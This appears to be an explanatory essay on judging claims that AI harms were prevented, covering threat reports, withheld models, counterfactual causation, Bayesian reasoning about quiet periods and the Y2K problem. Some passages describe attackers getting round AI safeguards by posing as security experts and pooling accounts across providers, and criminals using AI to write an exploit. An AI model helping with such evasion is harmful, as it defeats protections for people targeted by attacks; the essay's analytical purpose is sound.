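# Prevented AI harms: how they can be shown and how they are communicated to the public

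## Background: who claims to have prevented AI harms

In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that criminals had used an AI model to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool and write a program to exploit it. They planned to use the program against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and wrote that its own discovery "may have prevented" the program's use.

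A prevented harm is one that would have happened, or was likely to happen, if somebody had not taken a particular action. AI companies and government bodies now regularly claim to have prevented harms. These claims are hard to check because successful prevention leaves little evidence. An attack that never started, for example, leaves no damage to examine.

Checking Google's claim requires knowing whether the criminals would have gone ahead, whether their program worked, whether the intended victims had other protection, and whether the repair reached them in time. The public record answers these questions only in part. Google's analysts described prominent criminal groups planning the operation together, but did not explain how they learned of it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' own errors had probably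 interfered with the program, so the attack might have failed even if Google had not intervened. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) The flaw only let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login, so the attacker still needed a valid user name and password. The maker has since issued a patch, but Google did not name the tool, so outsiders cannot find out how many computers ran it or how quickly their owners installed the patch. Google did not name the criminals either, and its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said there were "good reasons" for not disclosing more, according to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*.

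The evidence that AI took part is stronger than the evidence of prevention. Google's analysts could study the program itself, which contained an invented severity score and the explanatory notes and textbook layout typical of code that language models write. Google expressed "high confidence" that AI was involved but said only "may" about prevention, which seems about right.

### The institutions

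Google's team is one of several preventive institutions in AI, which try to stop harms before they occur. AI companies usually divide this work between two teams. A safeguards team builds the training, filters and rules that keep a model from helping with dangerous tasks. A threat-intelligence team finds people who get around those protections, blocks them and studies how they did it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the threat-intelligence team is part of a larger Safeguards organization, according to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The Google Threat Intelligence Group has a broader job, defending Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Alphabet's users and customers against all hackers, whether or not they use AI. In the May case, Google did not believe that the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, so the discovery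 probably came more from ordinary security work than from monitoring what users typed into Gemini.

Both companies publish threat reports, which describe misuse of their models that they detected and stopped. The teams that write these reports can see requests and account records that no outsider sees. They also choose which cases to publish, and they work for the company whose product the criminals were using.

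The British and American governments have set up bodies that mainly test AI models and give advice. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models for risks to national security and public safety, works on safeguards and informs governments about its findings. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models for risks such as help with hacking or weapons and develops voluntary standards with industry.

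Regulators, by contrast, enforce binding rules. In the European Union, for example, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and can demand information from them. This difference affects how much evidence people outside a company get. A company that must report every incident above some threshold has less freedom to choose only those that make it look good. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. It compares systems run by regulators with those run by other agencies, and considers what mandatory and voluntary reporting each contribute.

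### Four kinds of claim

These institutions make four kinds of claims: that they blocked a request, held back a model from release, fixed a flaw before attackers used it, or found a danger in testing and reported it. Outsiders can check some of these claims much more fully than others.

A company blocks a request when its model refuses to answer, when a filter stops the answer, or when staff close the user's account. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, includes attempts at biological misuse. David Stiefel, a biosecurity specialist, wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the most encouraging part was that the company had detected and disrupted these attempts. Stiefel had only the company's account to rely on, and he quoted its warning that beneficial and harmful uses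 of biology are often difficult to tell apart. The company's records may look the same whether a refusal stopped a poisoner or hindered a vaccine researcher.

The same problem arises with hacking. The Google Threat Intelligence Group found hackers telling Gemini to act as a security expert and pretending to check a router for weaknesses. An honest security expert might type much the same thing. Closing an account also doesn't always stop the person behind it. Google saw hackers testing scripts that open paid accounts automatically and using software that pools accounts at several AI companies, so someone locked out of one account can continue with another.

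In April 2026, according to a Fortune newsletter that beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reproduces, Anthropic delayed the rollout of its Mythos model for fear of misuse and gave it first to selected organizations that could use it to find flaws in important software, under Project Glasswing. Anyone can confirm the delay, but it is much harder to know what criminals would have done with the model. When a company withholds a model from the public, even the company has no log of attempted misuse, as it would with blocked requests, because the people who might have misused the model never had access to it.

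In the May 2026 case, a flaw was fixed before attackers used it. Google had made a bolder claim of this kind in 2025. Its AI agent Big Sleep, which searches software for unknown flaws, had found a critical one in SQLite, a widely used database engine, with the help of intelligence from Google's analysts. In *A summer of security*, Google wrote that it had been able to "actually predict" that attackers were about to use the flaw, and to "cut it off beforehand." Google Cloud added that the attackers had "every intention of using" it. The flaw has a public entry in the standard catalog of software vulnerabilities, and an outsider can be sure that Google helped to fix it. But there is no public record of the attackers' intention, and Google refused to share any details of how it had foiled them, as SecurityWeek reported in *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*,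 so an outsider has to take Google's word that an attack was coming.

Finally, an institution may find a danger in testing and report it before anyone is harmed. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use, with those of closed models. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Other laboratories can repeat a test like this on the same models, so the finding is easier to check than a claim about what a criminal intended.

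However, a test result prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and even then it is hard to say how much credit the testers deserve. This result also affects what the companies can claim, because if a freely available model catches up within about half a year, refusing a hacker's request or delaying a model's release may postpone an attack rather than prevent it. A delay can still help a lot if defenders use the time to repair their software.

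### Terms for judging the claims

Each of these claims depends on a counterfactual, which here means what would have happened if nobody had taken the preventive action. In the May 2026 case, it is what would have happened if Google's analysts had never come across the criminals' program. Nobody can observe this, so any statement about it is an estimate, and its quality has to be assessed.

One way to make a better estimate is to compare with people, firms or countries that did not get the preventive measure. Suppose that other criminals had discovered the same flaw a month after the patch came out. Researchers could have compared the number of break-ins among administrators who had installed the patch by then with the number among those who had not. The comparison would mislead them if the prompt administrators were also more careful in other ways, such as using stronger passwords. Even this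 imperfect comparison is unavailable for many AI safeguards, because a company that adds a filter to its model generally adds it for every user at once.

It also helps to distinguish outputs from outcomes. An output is what an institution does, such as running tests, banning accounts or repairing flaws, and an outcome is the resulting change in harm. Outputs are easy to count. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times the previous year's figure, at a time when AI tools were making flaws faster and cheaper to find. That figure doesn't show how many break-ins the repairs prevented, because attackers might never have found most of the flaws, or might have done enormous damage with one of them. The repairs' side effects were much easier to see.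 Experts told the newspaper that rushed patches had probably caused some of that month's large computer outages, and Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also traced system failures to patches for flaws that AI had uncovered.

A near miss is an event that came close to causing serious harm but did not. A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. They can be hard to tell apart afterward, because in both cases somebody may have raised a warning and no harm followed. If the criminals' program would have worked, the events of May 2026 were a near miss, and Google deserves credit for preventing the harm. If the criminals' own mistakes would have kept it from working anyway, the warning about this attack was strictly a false alarm, even though the criminals and their plan were real.

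The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, separates actual harms, which it calls "AI incidents," from potential harms, or "AI hazards," in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. Yet its online monitor lists the May case as an incident. According to the monitor's entry, *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), the attempted attack was itself a harmful event, though intervention averted the damage. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the site warns readers not to take it as the OECD's official view. "Hazard" seems to fit the case better. A count of harms based on such a database will include some that did not occur.

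### Why the question was pressing in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the US president was making public statements about the danger from AI. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, citing, among other things, a cyberattack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face in July. President Donald Trump responded on September 14 that talk of AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX," and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump then made a prevention claim of his own, that the administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. At the end of the month Trump announced an accord with AI company leaders that included internal and external reviews of the technology,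 according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails," according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Trump's tone had changed more than his position. He was not against some guardrails even on the day before the "hoax" post, as Duster reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI but he is not against some guardrails* (2026), and on November 19 he still told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). That same week the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, told reporters that companies' patching could cause "short-term disruption," as The Straits Times reported. Institutions that wanted to restrict a model,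 or to keep up an expensive round of repairs, had to justify doing so to a government that doubted the worst dangers and to a public that had just been through the outages.

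## What it means to have prevented a harm, and what a quiet period proves

An institution that claims to have prevented a catastrophe commits itself to four premises:

1. The hazard was real.
2. Left alone, the hazard would have led to harm.
3. The institution's action removed the hazard.
4. Nothing else would have stopped the harm.

Evidence for one premise may not support another. In the May 2026 case, the criminals' program is good evidence that the hazard was real, but it can't show whether the repair came in time. Doubts about the premises also compound, so someone who thinks each of the four is 80% likely, given that the ones before it are true, should think the whole claim is only about 41% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

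### Danger, harm and remedy

A claim to have prevented a harm assumes that the hazard was real, and the usual objection is that there was no danger. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses a bodyguard who adds an antidote to a drink that no assassin has poisoned. The client survives, and hardly anyone would say that the antidote was the reason. It is surprisingly hard to define causation in a way that agrees with this judgment. Let A be 1 if the assassin adds poison and 0 if not, let B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and 0 if not, and let S be 1 if the client survives and 0 if not. Then S = max(1 − A, B), so the client survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote. An influential definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl counts the antidote as a cause of survival, because the client would die if there were poison and no antidote. The paper avoids this result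 by ranking situations by how normal they are and ignoring any imaginary situation that is not at least as normal as the real one.

A company that counts every blocked request as a prevented harm makes the mistake the paper tries to correct. If a vaccine researcher typed the request, for example, there was no harm for the filter to prevent.

A real danger can also end without causing harm. The criminals of May 2026 had made errors that might have stopped their own program. To decide whether harm would have followed, we have to work out what would have happened in a situation that never arose, and philosophers have a standard way of doing this. As Collins, Hall and Paul explain in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed looking at the possible worlds that are most like ours except that the imagined event happens. "If A had happened, C would have happened"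 is true if C happens in those worlds.

The difficulty is deciding which worlds are most like ours. Most people accept that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a wire fails is much more like ours than a world in ruins is. By that measure, pressing the button would not have started a war, and nobody could claim to have prevented one by keeping Nixon away from the button. Lewis's answer was to keep history as it was until shortly before the event, change just enough to let the event happen, and let the laws of nature run from there.

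Judging a prevention claim in this way means imagining that the preventive action never happened and that everything else stayed the same. In the May case, the criminals' errors and the victims' passwords stay as they were, so Google's critics can't assume a lucky power cut, and Google can't assume that the criminals' code was free of errors. Small details matter, because a match that would light if struck would not light if struck without oxygen. Where the outcome depends on chance, however, the method gives no definite answer. If nobody tossed a fair coin, we can say only that it had an even chance of landing heads, not that it would have done so. Most claims about prevented harms probably involve chance in this way.

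The institution's action may also have had little to do with the hazard's disappearance. A hacker who loses an account may already have given up the plan, or may open another account. Whether an action prevented harm also depends on what it is compared with. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against a default action. In its example, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would be happier with the clubs, but Alice hasn't harmed him, because the natural default is that she gives him nothing. Claims of prevention need a default too. A company that releases a powerful model with a filter has prevented some harm compared with releasing it without one, but compared with not releasing the model at all, it may have prevented nothing and added some risk. A company that reports only how many requests its filter blocked is using release without a filter as the default.

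### The ball, the wall and the window

Philosophers have had the most trouble with the premise that nothing else would have stopped the harm. The simplest test of causation is the but-for test: one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, describes a case that defeats it. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim drinks it and dies. If Assassin hadn't done it, Backup would have. Let A and B be 1 if Assassin and Backup, respectively, poison the coffee, and let D be 1 if Victim dies. Three equations describe the case:

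A = 1
B = not A
D = A or B

Replacing the first equation with A = 0 shows what would have happened without Assassin. B becomes 1 and D is still 1, so Victim dies either way, yet people judge that Assassin caused the death. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

The same thing happens with harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The paper concludes that the heart attack harmed him, although he would have died without it. It removes the heart attack while holding fixed the fact that the cannonball killed nobody, and in that case Batman lives.

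People are much less sure when the effect is something that did not happen. In an example that Michael McDermott published in 1995, a fielder catches a ball in front of a high, thick brick wall, and behind the wall is a window. Lewis, in *Causation as Influence*, thought it was defensible to say that the fielder saved the window, because the ball never reached the wall, and also defensible to say that the catch made no difference, because the window was safe behind the wall whatever the fielder did. This is preemptive prevention, in which one safeguard stops a harm that a second safeguard would have stopped anyway.

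John Collins's *Preemptive Prevention* (2000) suggested that people waver about whether the fielder deserves credit depending on how far-fetched they find the idea of the ball getting past the wall. Lewis adopted this idea and applied it to an example from Ned Hall, in which two fighters, flown by Billy and Hillary, escort a bomber. Billy shoots down an enemy interceptor, and Hillary would have done so if Billy had failed. The two cases have the same structure, but Billy seems to have a better claim to credit than the fielder because an interceptor might well slip past two pilots, while a ball is not going to pass through a brick wall.

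Experimental evidence on this is limited. Northcott's *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation* reports a study in which samples of about 40 people read short stories and rated causal statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). They mostly agreed (average 2.24) that a meteorite had caused a window to shatter, even though a second meteorite was right behind it. They mostly disagreed (average 5.80) that a fielder's catch had prevented a ball from reaching the moon, since gravity would have brought it down. Gravity is an extremely reliable backup, so the baseball result fits Collins's suggestion. But the second meteorite was also certain to break the window, and people still judged that the first had caused it to shatter, so the reliability of the backup can't be the whole explanation. Northcott attributes the difference to how the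 stories frame the events.

Northcott also defends the but-for test because it tells people what will change if they intervene, which is why most of science and much of law use it. A government usually needs to know this when it decides whether to keep paying for a safeguard. But it has to be careful when safeguards overlap, because each can fail the test alone even though the pair passes. If it removes the wall because the fielder never misses, and the fielder because the wall is there, the next ball will break the window.

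In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat humanity's protections against destruction by AI as layers, and suppose that humanity survives if any one of them works. They compare the problem to that of a castaway on a desert island. Two companies each send a boat, and the castaway gets on the first company's. They argue that to estimate the castaway's chances, one needs to know how likely the second company was to send a boat if the first had not, and that it doesn't matter whether the castaway survived because of the first company or because of both.

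One can measure a safeguard's contribution in the same way. If a filter stops 100 attacks in a year, and a later check would have stopped 95 of them, the filter prevented five harms, though the company may well report 100. If the two have the same weaknesses, the filter contributes even less, because the later check would have caught nearly everything the filter catches.

### Withholding a model when a rival is close behind

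Suppose that a company withholds a model that is very good at finding software flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026, and that a rival is six months from finishing an equally good one. The rival is like a second batter, who may break the window even though the fielder caught the first ball. The brick wall also seems to make the fielder's catch irrelevant, but it does so because it would have protected the window without him. Here, the equivalent of the wall would be something that made the company's own release harmless, such as good filters on the model or repairs that defenders had already finished.

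If the rival does release its model, the company has prevented whatever harm criminals would have done with its own model in those six months, and delayed the rest. Six months is realistic, given how closely open-weight models trailed closed ones in the AI Security Institute's tests. The company can do little about this alone. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race that no single player can stop, because the whole world would have to agree to a halt and each developer has reasons to continue.

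Delay and prevention are easy to confuse because every delay prevents the harm from happening at its original date. Lewis gives the example of the doctors who treated the wounds of Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw, so that he would live long enough to hang. They prevented his death from the wounds and helped to bring about his death by hanging. A claim to have prevented a harm is therefore clearer if it includes a date, such as "no attack of this kind before October" rather than "no attack."

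The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Suppose that misuse of a model would cost $50 million a month until defenders finished repairs that take ten months. If the company releases the model at once and the repairs begin then, the damage comes to $500 million. Now suppose the company holds the model back and a rival releases a comparable one six months later. If the defenders start work when the delay begins, four months of repairs remain when the rival's model arrives, and the damage is $200 million. The delay has then prevented $300 million of harm, though the defenders deserve much of the credit. If the defenders wait for the attacks to begin, the damage is still $500 million, but it starts six months later.

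### The probability of necessity

Since what would have happened is so often a matter of chance, it makes more sense to estimate how likely an action is to have prevented a harm than to insist on a yes or no. The probability of necessity is the chance that harm would have occurred without the action, given that somebody took the action and no harm occurred. If p0 is the risk of harm without the action and p1 is the risk with it, then

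probability of necessity = (p0 − p1) / (1 − p1)

Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening in any year without a safeguard and a 2% chance with it. Over 1,000 years, 100 would contain a disaster without the safeguard and 20 would with it, leaving 980 quiet years. The safeguard prevented a disaster in 80 of those quiet years, so the chance that it did so in any one of them is 80/980, or about 8%.

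The safeguard removes four fifths of the risk, but in any given quiet year it probably prevented nothing. An official who says after one quiet year that it prevented a disaster is very likely wrong, though the safeguard may still have been worth the money. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, lowering its yearly chance by eight percentage points saves $800 million a year on average, so the safeguard is a bargain at $100 million.

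The official's position also improves with time. If the risks stay the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance that the safeguard averted at least one disaster in n quiet years is 1 − ((1 − p0) / (1 − p1))ⁿ. With these figures, that chance passes one half after nine quiet years and reaches 57% after ten.

The formula needs two assumptions. One is no confounding, which means that the years with and without the safeguard don't differ in any other way that affects the risk. This assumption often fails because governments and companies tend to add safeguards when a danger is growing. If an analyst estimates p0 from the calmer years before the safeguard, the estimate will be too low, and a good safeguard may look useless or even harmful.

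Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show why with a medical example in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, their paper on how far one can predict an AI system from watching it. Two models of the same patients agree on everything one could observe about the results of two treatments, but disagree about what would happen if the patients also took a second drug that fixed their blood pressure. In one model, the first treatment would then beat the other 80% to 20%, while in the other model it would lose 40% to 80%. Observation alone can't settle which model is right, though Bellot and colleagues point out that it can often narrow the range of possible answers.

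The other assumption is that the safeguard never causes the harm it is meant to prevent. In the example, this means that the 20 disasters that happen with the safeguard are among the 100 that would have happened without it. If the harm in question is a computer outage, a security patch can violate this assumption by causing one. In the extreme case, the safeguard causes all 20 of the disasters that happen and averts all 100 that would have happened without it. The probability of necessity is then 100/980, or about 10%. Without the second assumption, we can say only that the probability is between 8% and 10%. It is higher when the safeguard causes some disasters because the safeguard must then avert more of the others to reach the same total.

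### What five quiet years show

In practice nobody knows p0 and p1, and people disagree about whether there is any danger at all. Three hypotheses are possible: there is no real danger, and the yearly risk of disaster is 0.1%; the danger is real but prevention works, and the yearly risk is 1%; or the danger is real and prevention is failing, and the yearly risk is 20%. Suppose someone who has no idea which is true gives each a probability of one third, and five years then pass without a disaster.

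To get the new probabilities, Bayes's rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of five quiet years under that hypothesis, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | Yearly risk | Chance of five quiet years | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real danger | 0.1% | 99.5% | 44% |
| Danger, working prevention | 1% | 95.1% | 42% |
| Danger, failing prevention | 20% | 32.8% | 14% |

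The quiet years make failing prevention much less likely, lowering its probability from 33% to 14%. They barely help settle whether prevention was working or unneeded, which is what people argued about after the Year 2000 computer problem caused little damage. They slightly favor the view that the institution is unnecessary, but waiting longer adds little evidence. After twenty quiet years, the probabilities are about 54% for no real danger, 45% for working prevention and 1% for failing prevention. It would take some 250 quiet years to favor no real danger over working prevention by ten to one.

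The conclusion someone draws from a quiet period depends heavily on their starting probabilities. Someone who at first thought "no real danger" nine times as likely as "working prevention" will think it 9.4 times as likely after five quiet years. Two people who disagreed about this at the start will reasonably go on disagreeing.

Other kinds of evidence are much more informative than a quiet period. If a disaster happened in the sixth year, the probability of "failing prevention" would jump from 14% to 86%, and that of "no real danger" would fall to about 1%. An institution can sometimes make its case without a disaster. Suppose that after the five quiet years investigators discover a serious attack in preparation, and that such a discovery is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The probability of "no real danger" then falls from 44% to 7%, and that of "working prevention"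 rises to 69%. These figures are invented, but they show why an institution that has caught people preparing an attack can answer its critics better than one that can only point to the absence of disasters.

### An upper limit on the risk

Quiet years can put an upper limit on the risk. If the risk is p every year and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual practice is to find the p that makes this chance 5%, and to say with 95% confidence that the real risk is no higher. That limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. It is 45% a year after five quiet years, 26% after ten, and 3% after a hundred. Showing in this way that a risk is below 1% a year takes about 300 quiet years.

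OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If no AI disaster of some carefully defined kind has happened in the four years since then, the upper limit on the yearly risk is 53%, which is too high to be reassuring. This figure assumes that the risk stayed constant, but the models of late 2026 can do many things that those of 2022 could not. It is also a limit only on p1, the risk with all the existing safeguards in place. Judging whether the safeguards are necessary also requires p0, the risk without them.

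"95% confidence" does not mean there is a 95% chance that the risk is below the limit. The philosopher Teruji Thomas illustrates this sort of error in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) with a medical test that misses fewer than 1% of cases. A negative result is strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but if the patient almost certainly had the disease before the test, the disease may still be quite likely afterwards.

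The record is much longer for natural dangers. Thomas discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall based on the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. The species would be about a million times as likely to survive that long with a yearly risk of natural extinction of one in 100 million as with a risk of seven in 100,000, which seems to rule out the higher figure. However, nobody would be here to do the calculation if the species had died out, and some researchers have argued that this undermines the estimate.

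### Disasters that leave no observers

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes the argument with a simple model. In the model, each of 1,000 Earth-like planets has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given period, and intelligent life survives an eruption only 10% of the time. Eruptions occur on 500 planets, and life survives on 50 of those and on all 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

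In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors who find one in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). As Q approaches zero, so does this share, and the factor by which it understates P grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could observe, and saw a possible sign of it in the scarcity of recent large impact craters. This is weak evidence, since large impacts are rare and few would be expected in any short period.

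In 1983, Hut and Rees reasoned that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for some 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this record is not reassuring, because nobody could have observed a different outcome. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* describes a similar argument about the Cold War, in which survival is no evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low, because anyone able to consider the question must live in a world that survived.

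Even if the argument were sound, it would apply to few AI cases. Ćirković and colleagues limited it to hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors and that are estimated largely from evidence found on Earth. They dealt mainly with natural hazards, because we can learn little about man-made ones from the distant past. The argument would not apply to a wave of AI-assisted break-ins, for example, because people would survive to record it.

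Thomas argues that the shadow makes no difference to estimates of extinction risk either. The calculation with 1,000 planets starts from a known risk and derives what the survivors will see. People on Earth must reason in the opposite direction, from what they see to a risk they don't know, and what they see includes the survival of life.

Suppose, for example, that life has lasted for eleven periods, that one of them contained an eruption, and that life survives 10% of eruptions. The chance of an eruption in each period could be 50% or 9% (one in eleven). Among planets where life has lasted for eleven periods, a history with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as common if the chance is 50%, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But life is 281 times as likely to last that long if the chance is 9%. Together, these favor 9% by 281 to 3.9, or about 72 to one. The ratio would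 be the same for a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses, where survival plays no part.

Thomas supports this with a thought experiment about Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened there. Jill can clearly treat that history as ordinary evidence about the risk of eruptions. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts and so should reach the same conclusion. What Jack should believe depends on the evidence Jack has, not on what other evidence was possible, so it doesn't matter that Jack could not have observed a fatal eruption in Earth's past.

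Thomas expects controversy over one step in this argument, which requires people to treat chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. But *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* also rejects the shadow, starting from the self-sampling assumption, a rival rule under which people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers. The objection to the anthropic shadow looks stronger than the argument for it.

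*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) applies similar reasoning to preventive institutions. In its example, Civilization A spends heavily on finding and deflecting asteroids, and none hits it, while Civilization B does nothing. As long as no asteroid comes, B believes its policy is succeeding, and if one does come, nobody is left to admit the mistake. The essay concludes that people should be very suspicious of neglect, because it looks more successful from the inside than it is.

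This is true of anyone who compares only the surviving civilizations. Thomas gives the parallel case of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. But if B has lasted for a very long time, its survival is evidence that asteroids rarely come. B would be wrong to conclude this only if its quiet period were short. A also has the advantage of a list of the asteroids it deflected, so it can estimate how often they would have hit if it hadn't been looking.

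## The preparedness paradox and the Year 2000 computer problem

The preparedness paradox is the mistake of concluding that preparation was unnecessary because there was little damage, when the preparation limited the damage. Suppose a town builds a levee, the river rises that spring, the houses stay dry, and the residents decide they wasted their money. They are making this mistake if the river would have flooded the town without the levee, but if the water never reached the levee, they are right that it did nothing that spring.

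The preparedness paradox cannot be used to prove that preparation worked. An official who cites it in answer to critics is assuming that the damage would otherwise have been worse, which is the point in dispute. General Omar Bradley used the phrase in a different sense in 1949, for the dilemma of military planners, who need an army so expensive that it could bankrupt the country.

### Similar ideas

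During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people questioned the restrictions because the predicted spread had not happened, and many commentators called this the "prevention paradox." The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had used that name in 1981 for a different problem, which does not involve anyone misjudging whether prevention worked. He meant that most cases of a disease can arise among people at low risk, because there are so many more of them. For example, older mothers are more likely to have a baby with Down syndrome, but younger mothers have most of the babies with the condition. If 10,000 people have a 5% risk of a disease and a million have a 0.2% risk, the small group will have 500 cases and the large one 2,000. A program for the high-risk group alone would miss four fifths of the cases.

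A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that turns out false because people acted on it. If a radio station predicts a traffic jam on a bridge, drivers may take another route and leave the bridge clear. The preparedness paradox arises only if drivers then decide that the station exaggerates, because they don't realize that its forecast kept the bridge clear.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easier to predict than it was. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who led the Senate's work on the Year 2000 problem, said he didn't know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or cause a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Someone who was equally unsure in 1998 but believed in 2000 that they had always expected a minor problem would show hindsight bias.

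Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's work on the problem, gave an example in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). People feared that elevators would stop, and it took about a year of testing to find out that they wouldn't. Calling the tests foolish because the elevators were fine would be outcome bias, since nobody knew that beforehand. It wouldn't be the preparedness paradox, because the elevators would have kept running without the tests.

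### The bug and the repairs

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is probably the best-known supposed case of the preparedness paradox. In the 1960s, when computer memory was expensive, programmers stored years as two digits. The historian Zachary Loeb, writing in Newsday, gives the example of October 22, 1965, which became 102265. Programs assumed that the missing digits were 19. A program that calculated ages by subtraction would give someone born in 1960 an age of 39 in 1999 (99 − 60) and −60 in 2000 (00 − 60). Some programs made errors before 2000. Shops refused credit cards that expired in "00," and a 104-year-old woman got a notice to report to kindergarten.

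The Conversation describes two standard repairs. Programmers could rewrite a system to store all four digits of the year or, where memory was short, make it read 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. Neither repair is difficult for a single date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*, the hard part was analyzing, correcting and testing all the systems that had to work together, because one uncorrected system could pass bad data to a corrected one.

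The biggest uncertainty was about the chips inside machinery. Koskinen put their number at 30 to 50 billion and said even the manufacturers couldn't tell him how many depended on the date. In late 1998 and early 1999, the projected failure rate was 2–3%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put it at 0.001%. For 40 billion chips, the estimate fell from about a billion failures to 400,000.

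Nobody knows the total cost of the repairs. The American government spent about $8.5 billion on its own systems, and the Commerce Department estimated $100 billion for the whole country. Koskinen thought the American total was nearly half the world's spending, which implies about $200 billion worldwide. The Senate committee also listed estimates of $320 billion from a research firm and $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist. All these figures overstate the cost of the bug itself, because many companies used the occasion to replace old systems they would have replaced within two or three years anyway.

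### What failed, and what officials said

Some systems failed despite the repairs. The Senate committee could not fully verify its list of failures, which includes a satellite-based military intelligence system, $50 million in Medicare payments that arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines in Delaware. On the Navajo Nation, seven of the eight police dispatch servers failed, and staff worked by hand until January 19. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column for programmers, mentions a video store that charged a late fee of $91,250, or $2.50 a day for a century.

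The repairs also caused some failures. In Milwaukee, a phone company's Y2K update put so many errors into the directory's government listings that the company had to reprint them. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency phone system broke down during Y2K tests two days before New Year's Eve.

The committee thought the full number of failures would probably never be known, because companies and countries had no reason to report them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of those countries.

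Within a week of the date change, some people were claiming that the bug had never existed and that consultants had invented it for profit (Rankin, *Rankin On Thursday*, 2000). On January 27, two House subcommittees held a hearing whose title included the question "did the world overreact, and what did we learn?" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Year 2000 computer problem*, 2000). Koskinen was one of the witnesses. In testimony that month or soon after, he said that everyone he knew who had worked on Y2K believed they had avoided "a major risk of systemic failure" (quoted in Loeb).

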